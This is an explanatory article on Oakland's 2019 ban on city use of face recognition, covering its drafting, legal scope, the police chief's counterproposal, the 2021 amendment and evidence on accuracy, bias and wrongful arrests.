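# Oakland's 2019 ban on city use of face recognition

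## How Oakland came to pass the ban

In 2019 the City Council of Oakland, California, banned all city departments, including the police, from obtaining or using face recognition, and from using information that anyone else had obtained with it. Face recognition is software that helps identify a person, or confirm who they are, from an image of their face. The Council imposed the ban by amending the city's 2018 surveillance ordinance, Chapter 9.64 of the Oakland Municipal Code. It voted on July 16 and again on September 17. Oakland became the third city in the United States with such a ban, after San Francisco and Somerville, Massachusetts.

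The Privacy Advisory Commission, a volunteer body that reviews surveillance technology and advises the Council, proposed the ban. The Oakland Police Department unsuccessfully asked for a narrower rule.

### How face recognition works

A face recognition program finds the face in an image, turns its features into a string of numbers and compares that string with stored ones. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software reports a match if the score reaches the match threshold, which someone has to set. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, which pair a face with the wrong person, but also makes the software miss more correct matches.

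Verification checks a face against one stored image, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification searches a database for similar faces and returns a list of possible matches. When a detective runs such a search, someone still has to work out whether any of the matches is the right person. A bigger database contains more strangers who look like the person in the picture.

Police can identify faces in live video or in a still image. Real-time use means scanning video to spot or follow people as they pass. CityLab, an online magazine about cities, gives the example of the 2001 Super Bowl in Tampa, where the city secretly scanned a crowd of 100,000 against a database of booking photographs and found 19 people with outstanding misdemeanor warrants. After-the-fact search means comparing a still image, usually from a crime scene, with a database. Police in Annapolis, Maryland, used a similar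 search in 2018, after a gunman killed five people at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper and refused to cooperate. Officers compared his photograph with millions of driver's license pictures and mugshots and quickly identified him.

Most of the later argument in Oakland was about whether a ban should cover both real-time face recognition and its use on recordings or photographs. The 2019 definition did not distinguish between the two. The Oakland City Council's draft *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) named them separately and made an exception for city staff who log in to a work phone with their face.

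### The Domain Awareness Center and the Commission

The Commission grew out of a fight over the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance hub that the city first planned for only the Port of Oakland, using federal money. In 2013 officials proposed extending it across the city for $11 million, to bring together cameras, gunshot detectors and license plate readers. Oakland had struggled with rising violent crime since 2005, and officials presented the hub as a way to fight crime and respond to emergencies. Privacy activists warned of mass surveillance that would fall hardest on poor neighborhoods of color. The city scaled the project back after emails came to light that, according to CityLab, revealed its real purpose was to spy on protesters.

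*Surveillance Ordinance*, a city staff report (DeVries, 2017), sets out the official steps that followed. On March 4, 2014, the Council resolved that even a port-only center could not open until an advisory body had written a policy on privacy and data retention. A temporary committee met for more than a year and wrote the policy, which the Council adopted on June 2, 2015, in a resolution that also called for a permanent committee. The Council created the Commission that December, and it began meeting in July 2016. (CityLab dates the first Commission to 2014, which better fits the temporary committee.) The Commission has nine seats: one for each of the seven council districts, one at large and one for the mayor's representative.

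The Commission's founding mandate included drafting a law on surveillance equipment. Its members began writing it with city staff in September 2016, discussed it at six monthly meetings and a public hearing, and approved a draft unanimously. The Council passed a revised version on May 15, 2018, as Ordinance No. 13489.

### What the 2018 ordinance required

The full text of that ordinance is in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2019) for May 2. A department that wants a new surveillance tool must notify the Commission's chair before applying for a grant. It then writes an impact report and a use policy. The impact report covers how the tool works, where the department might deploy it, what it costs, how it could affect civil liberties, what alternatives exist, and other governments' experience with it. The use policy specifies who may use the tool and for what purposes,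 how long the city keeps the data, and who else may see them.

The Commission reviews both documents and gives the Council nonbinding advice to adopt, modify or reject the policy. If the Commission makes no recommendation within 90 days, the department may go to the Council without one. The Council must then hold a public hearing. It may approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil rights and civil liberties, and that no alternative with a lower cost or a lighter effect on those rights would work as well. The department reports every year on each approved tool, and the Council reconsiders its finding. Anyone can sue to enforce the ordinance, and a person subjected to surveillance in violation of it can recover at least $1,000, or $100 a day if that is more.

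The ordinance already listed "facial recognition software" as a surveillance technology, so from May 2018 OPD needed the Council's approval to acquire it. Under the 2019 amendment, OPD could no longer seek that approval.

### Why the backers wanted more than case-by-case approval

At its May 2, 2019 meeting, the Commission also considered a draft policy for remote, live-streaming cameras, which OPD's Bruce Stoffmacher presented. Members worried about the cameras' use at public gatherings, particularly how large a gathering had to be before police could use them. The chair, Brian Hofer, suggested that a small group work on the policy with OPD, and the Commission postponed the item to June. The approval process normally works like this, by bargaining over conditions, but Hofer and his allies did not want to bargain over face recognition.

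Supporters of the ban were partly concerned about how widely face recognition could be used. CityLab pointed out that police cannot secretly take fingerprints or DNA from a crowd at a distance, but can use cameras and face recognition to identify people without their knowledge and follow them around a city. The software also needs no special camera. Mike Katz-Lacabe of Oakland Privacy, a local activist group, noted that anyone with ordinary video can send it elsewhere for analysis. The 2018 ordinance addressed this in principle by requiring new approval to use an existing tool for a new purpose. But a camera looks the same when its footage is run through new software, so a breach would be hard to see from outside.

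Hofer told Fortune (2019) that his biggest concern was that the technology would "get too good and be the perfect form of surveillance." Aaron Peskin, the San Francisco supervisor who sponsored that city's ban, similarly considered face recognition "uniquely dangerous and oppressive" even if it came to work equally well for all races, according to VentureBeat (2019). This concern seems to be the strongest reason for going beyond case-by-case review. A use policy can address inaccuracy, for example by requiring test results or a higher match threshold, but it can do much less about a harm that grows as the software improves.

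Other supporters emphasized the technology's limitations, including Council President Rebecca Kaplan, who sponsored the ban. Sameena Usman of the Council on American-Islamic Relations told the Commission that inaccurate software in police hands could lead to wrongful deaths.

The text of the 2018 ordinance supplies a more technical legal reason for the ban, which is that the approval rules had gaps. Staff could temporarily use an unapproved tool in an emergency, or at an event of 10,000 people or more that was likely to draw national attention and gave reason to expect an emergency. The rules also didn't stop outsiders from giving police evidence derived from surveillance technology for a criminal investigation, so a neighboring agency could apparently have run a face search and passed the result to OPD without a vote in Oakland.

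*Facial Recognition Bans Handcuff Law Enforcement* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, responded to San Francisco's vote by arguing that a blanket ban would make crimes harder to investigate and do nothing about racial bias in policing. It called for oversight, testing and guidance instead. Oakland already had much of that oversight, and the people who ran it thought it inadequate for face recognition. Their judgment carries some weight, though they had less than a year's experience with the ordinance. They were also judging possible future use, since according to CityLab neither Oakland's police nor San Francisco's were using face recognition at the time.

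The ban also fit poorly with the idea behind the 2018 law. Tracy Rosenberg, another organizer with Oakland Privacy, told CityLab that the aim had been "a process that could handle whatever came down the pike," because rules for one technology go out of date when the technology changes. The ban was a rule for one technology, and in effect it decided the ordinance's test of benefits against costs for every use at once, before any department had filed an impact report.

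### From the Commission to the Council

Hofer and Heather Patterson, the mayor's representative on the Commission, brought the amendment to the May 2 meeting. According to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2019), four members of the public spoke, all in support: Usman, Katz-Lacabe, Henry Gage of the Coalition for Police Accountability, and Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California. The six commissioners present voted unanimously for the amendment; two of the nine seats were vacant and one member was absent. The people at the meeting were sympathetic to the amendment, so it was not much of a test of opinion in the city.

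The Commission cannot make law, so the amendment needed a sponsor on the Council, and Kaplan took it up. CityLab had expected the Council's Public Safety Committee to consider it in May and the full Council to vote in early June, but the schedule slipped. A May 23 agenda from the City of Oakland (2019) lists Kaplan's item for the committee's June 11 meeting. The item then appears on the June 25 agenda, the City of Oakland's *Public Safety Committee* (2019), with a supplemental report from OPD added.

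Three weeks later the item reached the full Council. On the eve of the vote, the campaign group Fight for the Future (2019) called the series of local bans "a watershed moment." The Council approved the ordinance unanimously on July 16. Councilmember Noel Gallo did not vote against the ban, though he had earlier sounded supportive of the technology, telling the *San Francisco Chronicle* that Oakland had a good amount of crime and too few police, and that people who commit crimes should be "clearly identified."

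The July vote was the first of two. Biometric Update's *Oakland moves closer to banning local agency use of facial recognition* reported this correctly and gave September 17 as the date of the second reading. Most coverage treated the matter as settled, including ABC7 News' *Oakland bans city use of facial recognition tech* (2019) and Gizmodo's *Oakland Becomes Third U.S. City to Ban Government Use of Face Recognition*. As a result, July 2019 became the date usually given for the ban. Common Dreams (2019) mentioned the September vote but called it "procedural."

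That was a fair forecast. The Tenth Amendment Center (2019), an advocacy group for limiting federal power, reported on September 18 that the Council had given final approval the day before, the date Biometric Update had given in July, with "no dissenting votes." That phrase is a little weaker than "unanimous" because some members could have been absent or abstained.

The political decision to ban face recognition came on July 16, but the ban did not become law until September 17. It took nine weeks to go from introduction to passage, compared with two for the 2018 ordinance. During those nine weeks, the only limits on OPD's use of the technology were the approval rules already in force.

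### Whether Oakland followed San Francisco

Common Dreams described Oakland as "following the lead of San Francisco and Somerville," and both cities did vote before Oakland. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors passed its ordinance on May 14 by eight votes to one, with Catherine Stefani against and two supervisors absent, according to *Surveillance Legislation* (2019), a memo from the technology business group sf.citi to its members. This too was the first of two votes, with the second due within a week. Somerville's City Council voted unanimously on June 27, as the ACLU of Massachusetts (2019) reported, and the mayor signed the measure the next day, according to Boston Magazine's *In Landmark Vote, Somerville City Council Blocks Law Enforcement*.

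Oakland's Commission endorsed its ban on May 2, twelve days before San Francisco's board voted and eight weeks before Somerville's council did, so it could not have been copying a ban that another city had already passed.

San Francisco's text for the ban itself probably came first, and Oakland could have copied it while it was still a proposal. Peskin had introduced the San Francisco ordinance on January 29, according to an earlier post from the Tenth Amendment Center (2019). An early draft of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* defines face recognition and imposes the ban in nearly the same words as the version the Commission approved in May, except that Oakland's adds "request" to the list of forbidden acts. VentureBeat also reported in mid-May that Oakland was working from San Francisco's language.

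Other parts of the text suggest that San Francisco may have borrowed from Oakland. Oakland's May 2 draft excused staff who received face recognition results without asking for them, provided that they logged the fact. Peskin's early draft had no such clause. It appears in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' text as a committee amendment of May 6, four days after the Oakland meeting. The dates are too close together to prove borrowing, especially as San Francisco's police had been submitting amendments of their own. The rest of San Francisco's ordinance is better evidence. Most of it sets up an approval process for surveillance technology in general, which Oakland had done a year earlier. Several of its opening findings repeat Oakland's almost verbatim, so either one city drew on the other or both used a common model. According to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs, Peskin said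 that San Francisco was the seventh city to attempt some form of this regulation.

The two texts probably look alike because some of the same people worked on both. The podcast network TWiT billed Hofer as "the driving force behind San Francisco's facial recognition ban." TWiT had reason to promote its guest, but Biometric Update's *Oakland considers banning public facial recognition use* also credited him with helping to draft city rules around the Bay Area. The two bills seem to have been part of one regional campaign, with San Francisco's coming to a vote first. Somerville voted before Oakland only because Oakland's schedule slipped. CityLab had expected the Oakland Council to vote in early June, about three weeks before Somerville did.

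## What the ordinance forbids, and what the police asked for instead

The ban is short, consisting of a definition, a list of forbidden acts, and an exception for information that staff receive without asking. The draft that the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission approved on May 2 defined face recognition technology as any "automated or semi-automated" process that "assists in identifying or verifying" someone by their face. Haskins (2019) quoted the same definition in *Oakland Becomes Third U.S. City to Ban Facial Recognition*, written for Vice on the day of the July vote.

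The definition is broad. "Semi-automated" and "assists" cover software that only suggests candidates and leaves the decision to a detective. "Identifying or verifying" covers both searching a database and checking against one stored image. Because the definition describes a process rather than a product, it applies no matter who owns the software or whether anyone paid for it. It also applies to both live and recorded images, which the police wanted the Council to treat differently.

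By January 2021 the definition had a second part, covering software that logs features of a person's face, head or body to infer emotion, associations, expressions or location. This would include a camera system that tracked someone down a street by their build without identifying them by name.

The ordinance forbids the city to obtain, retain, request, access or use face recognition technology or any information obtained from it. "Obtain" covers a free trial as well as a purchase, and "retain" covers keeping a system a department already has. "Request" and "access" cover systems that belong to others. If the ban had not covered information, OPD could have used the results of other agencies' searches without owning any software.

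The exception protects "inadvertent or unintentional" receipt, access or use of such information. Under the May draft, it applied only if staff had not asked for the information and they logged it in the annual surveillance report. The exception omits retention, which is one of the five forbidden acts. The parallel clause in the San Francisco Administrative Code includes it. An Oakland detective who was sent a name and left it in the case file therefore had less protection than a San Francisco detective who did the same.

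### Why the ban moved to its own section

The May draft put the ban in section 9.64.030, which lists when a department needs the Council's approval. It was still there on May 23, according to the agenda item in the City of Oakland's *Face Recognition Technology* (2019). The adopted ordinance gives the ban its own section, 9.64.045, which made it considerably stronger.

Section 9.64.035 lets staff temporarily use surveillance technology during emergencies and very large events "without following the provisions of Section 9.64.030." If the ban had stayed in 9.64.030, this exception would apparently have lifted both the ban and the approval rules. OPD could then have argued for scanning the crowd at a very large protest, which is close to the use that worried the ban's supporters most.

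The ban's opening words also changed. The May draft began "notwithstanding any other provision of this Section." The Oakland City Council's January 2021 amendment, which reprints the ban, says "notwithstanding any other provision of this Chapter (9.64)," which directly overrides the emergency exception.

The wider wording very probably dates from 2019. Once the ban had its own section, the old phrase would have been pointless, because the ban could override nothing in that section except its own exception. The section's original heading also closely resembles the title of Kaplan's item on the city's June 25 agenda, which suggests that the redrafting happened between late May and late June. Even with the narrower wording, the emergency exception would have been a poor defense for a face search, because it waives only 9.64.030.

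The chapter-wide wording also makes the ban prevail over the 2018 clause that allows police to receive evidence from outsiders. That clause is also in 9.64.030 and applies "notwithstanding any other provision of this Section." Under the May draft, each clause would have been worded to override the other, and a judge would have had to choose between them.

The drafters also changed who the ban covers. The May draft applied to "any City staff," which the ordinance defines as personnel the City Administrator has authorized to seek Council approval for surveillance technology. Read literally, that definition leaves out most detectives. The adopted text applies to "the City or any City staff," and "City" means every department, agency, bureau and subordinate division. Gizmodo's report on the July vote already described the ban as covering both the city and its staff.

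### What a detective can do with a robbery video

Suppose an OPD detective has a still from a shop's security camera that shows a robber's face.

The detective may not run the still through any face recognition software, including the department's own, a free website or another agency's system that the detective can log in to. The ban applies however serious the robbery was and however urgently the detective needs a name.

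Asking another agency to run a face recognition search is also illegal. As Biometric Update noted in July 2019, the ban extends to systems that other law enforcement agencies own and operate. A detective who makes such a request breaks the law even if the search finds nothing, and obtaining a name from it is a further violation.

A wanted bulletin is a harder case because the detective asks for an identification but not for a face search. The detective might send the still to neighboring departments and ask whether anyone recognizes the man, and an officer there might run a face search and reply with a name. The exception depends on whether staff requested or solicited information obtained from face recognition, so a detective who expected officers to identify the man from memory probably qualifies, while one who knew the other department would run the picture through its software probably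 does not.

If another agency sent a name unprompted, the 2019 exception applied as long as the detective logged it. The text was much less clear about what the detective could do next. "Inadvertent or unintentional" seems to describe use as well as receipt, so knowingly following up a name from a face search looks like a violation. But neither of the exception's conditions required the detective to discard the name. At about the same time, Berkeley City Council (2019) was considering a more permissive clause, under which evidence about a specific crime that might have come from face recognition was not a violation if nobody had intentionally solicited it.

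The ban does not cover detectives' older methods. Officers can show a still image to witnesses and colleagues, publish it, or look through booking photographs themselves, because none of these methods is automated.

### Penalties, and who can still use face recognition

The ban is enforced mainly through lawsuits, which the surveillance ordinance already allowed. Any person may ask the Superior Court to order the city to stop a violation, even if their own face wasn't searched, so an activist group could sue. If another government agency has received the data, the plaintiff can add that agency to the case where state and federal law permits.

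Only people whom the city subjected to the technology, or whose information it obtained or used unlawfully, can recover damages. They can recover their actual losses, with a minimum of $1,000 or $100 a day, whichever is greater. If OPD kept an unlawful match on file for a year, the minimum would be $36,500. A plaintiff who wins also recovers costs and reasonable attorneys' fees, which probably do more than the damages to persuade a lawyer to take the case. City employees who break the rules may face retraining, suspension or dismissal, subject to due process and their union agreements.

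The enforcement section has no criminal penalty. It also does not require courts to exclude evidence from an unlawful search, so a defendant who wanted it excluded would need another legal basis.

The larger difficulty is finding out that a search took place. A person arrested after a face search may never learn how police got their name. The ordinance helps a little by protecting employees from retaliation for reporting violations and by voiding any secrecy terms that conflict with it in future surveillance contracts.

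The ordinance applies only to the city government, wherever it operates. A store in downtown Oakland can scan its customers, and the ordinance does not stop the Alameda County Sheriff, the California Highway Patrol or the FBI from using face recognition within the city limits. Haskins was wrong to describe the law as a ban on face recognition "in public spaces," because the ban depends on who is using the technology rather than where.

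Joint operations complicate the ban. In an April 2019 memo in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's May agenda, Police Chief Anne Kirkpatrick reported that one OPD officer belonged to the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Force and had access to FBI data systems. FBI agents are free to run face searches, but the OPD officer works for Oakland and has to follow OPD policy, so the ban presumably applies to that officer even in the FBI's office.

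### Chief Kirkpatrick's counterproposal

Kirkpatrick set out OPD's objections in a report to the Council's Public Safety Committee. According to Haskins, she said that OPD had nothing that could be described as facial recognition and no plans to acquire it. But she thought the technology could help police and advised against a total ban.

She proposed instead that the Council ban only real-time use. As ABC7 News summarized it, the Council would forbid uses such as scanning live surveillance video for wanted suspects. Police could still use face recognition after a crime to compare a picture of a suspect with existing records.

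Kirkpatrick wanted OPD to be able to use the results of face recognition searches run by the San Mateo County Sheriff's Office, across the bay. The office had what she called an "in-house facial recognition system" that searched its booking photographs. Other agencies sometimes used the system through the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC), which shares information among police forces in the region. OPD already sent NCRIC reports of suspicious activity, according to Kirkpatrick's April memo. It is unclear whether OPD had ever used San Mateo's search results.

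She also wrote that the city's existing rules provided "adequate thresholds for reviewing any possible future requests to test or purchase" the technology. Security Magazine reported her as saying that police could not buy any technology without the Commission's approval, and that she saw no reason to change this. That overstates the Commission's power, since it only advises and the Council decides, but OPD would still have had to make its case in public and win a vote to get face recognition.

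There are good reasons to distinguish real-time from after-the-fact use. A live scan checks everyone who walks past a camera, and nearly all of them have done nothing to attract police attention. An after-the-fact search starts with a crime and a picture of someone who may have committed it. A detective then has time to check the result, whereas an officer who gets an alert from a live camera may have to act within seconds. The San Mateo database was also limited to people police had already booked, so most Oakland residents would not have been in it.

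Kirkpatrick's argument about safeguards is weaker, because it does not cover the searches she wanted to keep. She wrote about requests to "test or purchase" software, and sending a photograph to San Mateo is neither. The 2018 ordinance required the Council's approval for a written or continuing agreement to share surveillance technology or its results. But detectives could perhaps have asked for searches one at a time without such an agreement, and the clause on outside evidence would have protected the results. The Council could have closed this gap by requiring a use policy for outside searches, a reasonable compromise that Kirkpatrick does not seem to have offered.

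### Why the Council banned both uses

Supporters of the full ban had anticipated the police proposal. On July 15, Fight for the Future warned in *It’s time for Oakland to join the list of cities* (2019) that local police wanted "post-hoc facial recognition" and urged the Council to pass the ban without "watered down amendments."

Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy gave the most direct answer to Kirkpatrick, telling Haskins that relying on San Mateo's system would amount to "outsourcing of a problematic technology." Even if Oakland wasn't scanning faces in real time, she argued, using the system and treating it as normal would help fund its development and spread it through law enforcement. This is a fair objection to the idea that OPD could keep its distance from face recognition while benefiting from it. Her point about funding is less persuasive, since San Mateo had built its system without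 Oakland and would presumably have kept it anyway.

Some of the supporters' other arguments were about live cameras. Rosenberg warned of software flagging innocent people with darker skin to police as criminals "in real time," but Kirkpatrick's proposal would have banned that use. Although searching booking photographs for one robber does not track anyone, Matt Cagle of the ACLU said that the technology gave police an "unprecedented ability to track people" and that "you simply cannot leave your face at home."

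However, software can search yesterday's footage from a hundred cameras and work out where a person went, whom they met and which protest they attended. This is nearly as intrusive as following the person live. A ban limited to real-time use would have permitted such searches unless the Council also restricted what kinds of images police could search and for which crimes.

Mistakes are a risk in both kinds of use. In a memo that Haskins quoted, Council President Rebecca Kaplan wrote that misidentification could lead to "the misuse of force, false incarceration, and minority-based persecution." Force is mainly a danger when an officer responds to a live alert, but a wrong name from a still photograph can just as easily put someone in jail. Determining how often that happens, and to whom, would require evidence beyond Kaplan's memo.

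Kaplan gave four grounds for the ban: face recognition was often inaccurate, lacked established ethical standards, was invasive, and had a high potential for government abuse. These concerns apply to more than live video, and they are the best available explanation of why the Council went further than OPD wanted. Kaplan also treated the issue as a matter of rights rather than trade-offs, so a partial ban would have had little appeal. She told Security Magazine that privacy and equal protection "are fundamental and we cannot surrender them."

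Brian Hofer, the Commission's chair, took a similar position in KTVU's *Oakland Privacy Commission recommends against using facial recognition technology*. He objected to the technology "even if it becomes perfectly accurate." He also acknowledged that the ban was mostly symbolic, since he knew of no city agency that used the software. That was true of software Oakland might own, but less true of San Mateo's, because the police chief had specifically asked to keep access to it.

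A full ban is also easier to enforce, although it is unclear whether this influenced the Council. Under the adopted rule, someone who discovers a face search has to prove only that OPD ran or requested it. Kirkpatrick's rule would also have required them to establish whether the video was live and whether police were investigating a crime that had already happened.

### The January 2021 amendment

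At the Commission's July 2, 2020 meeting, Hofer presented a proposal to extend the ban to other biometric technology and to predictive policing (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, *Special Meeting Minutes*, 2020). The Commission backed the changes unanimously, according to the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Community Support for the Privacy Advisory Commission’s Proposed Amendments* (2020), a coalition letter to the Council. Burbank reported in *Oakland becomes first in the nation to ban predictive policing biometric surveillance* (2021) that the Council passed the amendment unanimously and that it took effect on January 12, 2021.

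The amended section bans "biometric surveillance technology," which means software that uses face recognition or other remote biometric recognition "in real time or on a recording or photograph." This definition does not make Kirkpatrick's distinction. The other forms include identifying people from a distance by their bodies or behavior, and identifying them by voice. The Council's opening findings mention that the US Defense Department was testing a laser that could identify people by their heartbeat from up to 200 meters away, and that Chinese police had tested software that recognizes how people walk.

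Predictive policing technology is software that uses existing data to forecast where or when crime is likely, or who is likely to be connected to it. The Council found that forecasts based on arrest data can reflect past racism. Police may still map past crimes.

OPD got some of what it wanted this time. In September 2020 it asked for an exemption for technology already in use at its crime laboratory, and the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's debate that month centered on the request. The final text describes the laboratory's biometric tools as vital for solving violent crimes and distinguishes them from the tools it bans. It also exempts fingerprints and palm prints that officers take by hand during an investigation or detention.

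The new rules on unsolicited information are much stricter. If another agency sends an Oakland detective a name from a face search, the detective must destroy every copy on discovering where it came from and may not use it for any purpose. The only exception is for exculpatory evidence (evidence that helps a suspect) that the law requires police to keep or use. Staff must also report in writing to the Commission's next regular meeting on what the city has done to prevent a repeat, and the report then goes to the Council. Under the 2019 rules, a line in the annual report was enough. The detective would still know the name after destroying every copy, and it would be hard to prove that a later investigation of the same man did not draw on it.

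The amendment also deals with phones. Unlocking a phone with its owner's face is "verifying an individual," so under the May 2019 draft a city employee would have broken the law by unlocking a work phone this way. Buying the phone could also have been a violation, since the department would have obtained face recognition technology with it.

San Francisco had run into the same problem, and in December 2019 its Board of Supervisors amended the city's ban to let departments possess devices with built-in face recognition under certain conditions. A Berkeley City Council committee had anticipated the problem on September 16, 2019, the day before Oakland's final vote, when it recommended a ban with an exception for personal communication devices.

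Under Oakland's 2021 text, an unmodified phone or tablet is not surveillance technology as long as staff use its face recognition only to log in for city business. The biometric ban applies only to surveillance technology, so an employee can unlock a work phone by looking at it but may not use the same phone to identify someone else.

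## What tests and wrongful arrests show about accuracy and bias

Rebecca Kaplan's memo to the Council complained that face recognition was inaccurate, relied on biased data, was invasive, and was open to government abuse. *Oakland City Council committee to discuss ban on facial recognition technology* (Piedmont Exedra, 2019) reports that her examples of abuse were the persecution of Muslims in China and of police accountability activists in Baltimore. Better software could address the complaints about accuracy and bias but not those about invasiveness and abuse, and greater accuracy would make that kind of persecution easier.

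Police need rules about picture quality because bad pictures cause errors, and they would need rules about whom they may search for even if the software made no errors. Kaplan concentrated on picture quality. Her memo, as quoted in Smith's *Oakland, California Bans Facial Recognition*, accepted that leads would probably become more accurate but warned that without rules on what police could submit, "garbage in will still lead to garbage out." She was probably drawing on a May 2019 report from Georgetown Law. The Oakland Post's *Public Safety Committee Recommends Oakland Ban on Facial Recognition Software* quoted its finding that there were "no rules when it comes to what images police can submit."

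For evidence of inaccuracy, Kaplan relied mainly on a study from the MIT Media Lab and a test by the ACLU.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The MIT study, by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested whether commercial software could tell men from women. The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which gave them a wide range of skin tones and a fairly even split between men and women. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale that the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves. They then ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The products misclassified these shares of each group:

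| Software | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The results for darker-skinned women were very poor, given that random guessing would get about half of the faces wrong. This was not apparent from the products' overall accuracy, which ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%.

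To check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments could explain the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and showed both lighter- and darker-skinned members. The gap remained, with error rates of 23.8% to 36.0% for darker-skinned women.

The finding seems solid, but it is about programs that classify faces by gender. These programs don't search for a particular person, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often a police search would produce the wrong name. Kaplan nevertheless cited the study as evidence that face recognition "disproportionately misidentifies darker-skinned women." Buolamwini and Gebru were more careful, and called for similar tests of identification and verification. They also cited more relevant research from 2012, in which Klare and colleagues found that systems used by US police were less accurate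 for women, Black people and adults under 30.

The study gives some support to Kaplan's claim about biased data. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection of test photographs and 86.2% of another. But the three companies had not disclosed what data they trained their products on, so unbalanced training data was a likely but unproven cause of the errors.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results as *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, so Kaplan's figure of 34.7% was out of date when she used it. The follow-up also tested Amazon's Rekognition, which misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, according to Harvard Science Policy. Companies could evidently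 greatly reduce these errors quickly, but a city could not assume that its vendor had done so.

### The ACLU's test of Amazon Rekognition

The ACLU's test was closer to police work because it involved searching a database. The ACLU used the default settings of Amazon's Rekognition to compare all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 public mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*. Rekognition matched 28 members with mugshots of other people, Snow (2018) reported in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*.

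About 40% of the false matches were of people of color, who made up only 20% of Congress, as Axios' *Why it matters* (2018) noted. That is roughly 11 of the 28. Equal error rates would produce about six on average, and a result at least as lopsided as 11 less than 2% of the time.

The mix of people in the mugshots, rather than bias in the software, could also explain the disparity. If the mugshots included a disproportionate number of people of color, members of color had more potential lookalikes. Police search the same kind of photographs, so their searches could produce the same disparity even if the software were unbiased.

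Amazon objected that the ACLU had left the match threshold at its default of 80%, and said it advised police to use at least 95%. This is a good reason not to treat the 28 false matches as typical of the results a careful police department would get. The objection is a weaker defense of the product, because Amazon had chosen the default and, as Axios pointed out, nothing forced police to follow its advice. Amazon also told Axios that people should use Rekognition's results "to review and consider options using their judgement," so the quality of that judgment matters.

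### Why large databases produce wrong names

The ACLU's figures also show how a tiny error rate can become a practical problem. Rekognition compared each member of Congress with 25,000 mugshots, or about 13.4 million comparisons in all. Fortune (2018) reported that the false matches involved 28 mugshots, which is about one false match per 480,000 comparisons. Even so, Rekognition produced a false match for about 5% of the members.

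Multiplying the number of photographs searched by the chance of a false match in each comparison gives an estimate of the number of false matches in a search. At a rate of one in 480,000, a search of 25,000 photographs produces 0.05 false matches on average, or about one every 19 searches, and a search of 1.6 million produces more than three.

Suppose police search those 1.6 million photographs for 100 robbers. Fifty of them are in the database, and the software finds 40. It also returns about 330 innocent people, so only about one match in nine is correct.

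Now suppose police raise the threshold until false matches are 100 times rarer. A higher threshold would also cause more misses, but if the software still found 40 robbers, it would return only three or four innocent people, and more than nine names in ten would be right. But if false matches were still 100 times more common for one group than for everyone else, searches for people in that group would be as unreliable as before.

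This example assumes that the software reports only faces that score above a threshold. Some police systems instead return a fixed number of the closest faces, however low their scores. If the robber isn't in the database, or is there but the software misses him, everyone on that list is innocent. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, pointed out that a system with a 50% miss rate would return only wrong results in half of its searches.

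### What NIST found

Better evidence came in December 2019, three months after Oakland's final vote, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). NIST, the federal agency that tests face recognition software, evaluated 189 algorithms and found that most performed differently for different demographic groups. In one-to-one comparisons, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

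Database searches are more relevant to police work. NIST tested these searches on 1.6 million FBI mugshots and found more false matches for African American women (Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition Software*). Some algorithms did not have this problem, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

Kaplan had thus used a study of a different task to reach a conclusion that was right for many algorithms. But the results also support a more selective policy, in which a city allows only software that did well in NIST's tests. Such a policy would have been awkward for OPD, which wanted to rely on San Mateo's system and would presumably have had to accept whatever algorithm that system used.

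The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, emphasized that only four of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any demographic group. But 1% is a poor standard for judging whether a search is safe. A false match rate normally refers to a single comparison, so at 1% a search of 1.6 million photographs would produce 16,000 wrong matches, too many for police to use the software.

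The best software has since improved. In *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, an article about a June 2026 lawsuit, Biometric Update described the differences between groups as very low for the top-ranked algorithms in NIST's latest benchmarks. This substantially weakens the claim that face recognition is inherently biased.

High accuracy on mugshots doesn't show how well the software works on a picture from a shop's security camera. EPIC noted that algorithms that did very well on mugshots had error rates above 20% on side views, poor webcam images and pictures from kiosks. It also noted that NIST did not regularly test the kinds of images police often have. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 review, concluded that accuracy is much lower on surveillance images and harder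 to measure, and that errors on such images seem to be much more common for some groups.

### Known wrongful arrests

By June 2026, the ACLU had counted 15 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after an incorrect face recognition result (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). Other counts are lower. The Federation of American Scientists found at least nine documented cases as of March 2026, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 896* refers to at least eight people. The ACLU's list is probably the most complete, because the ACLU represents some of the victims and follows the cases closely. A Kentucky case may bring the total to 16, since Kentucky is not among the nine states where the ACLU of Maryland reported known cases.

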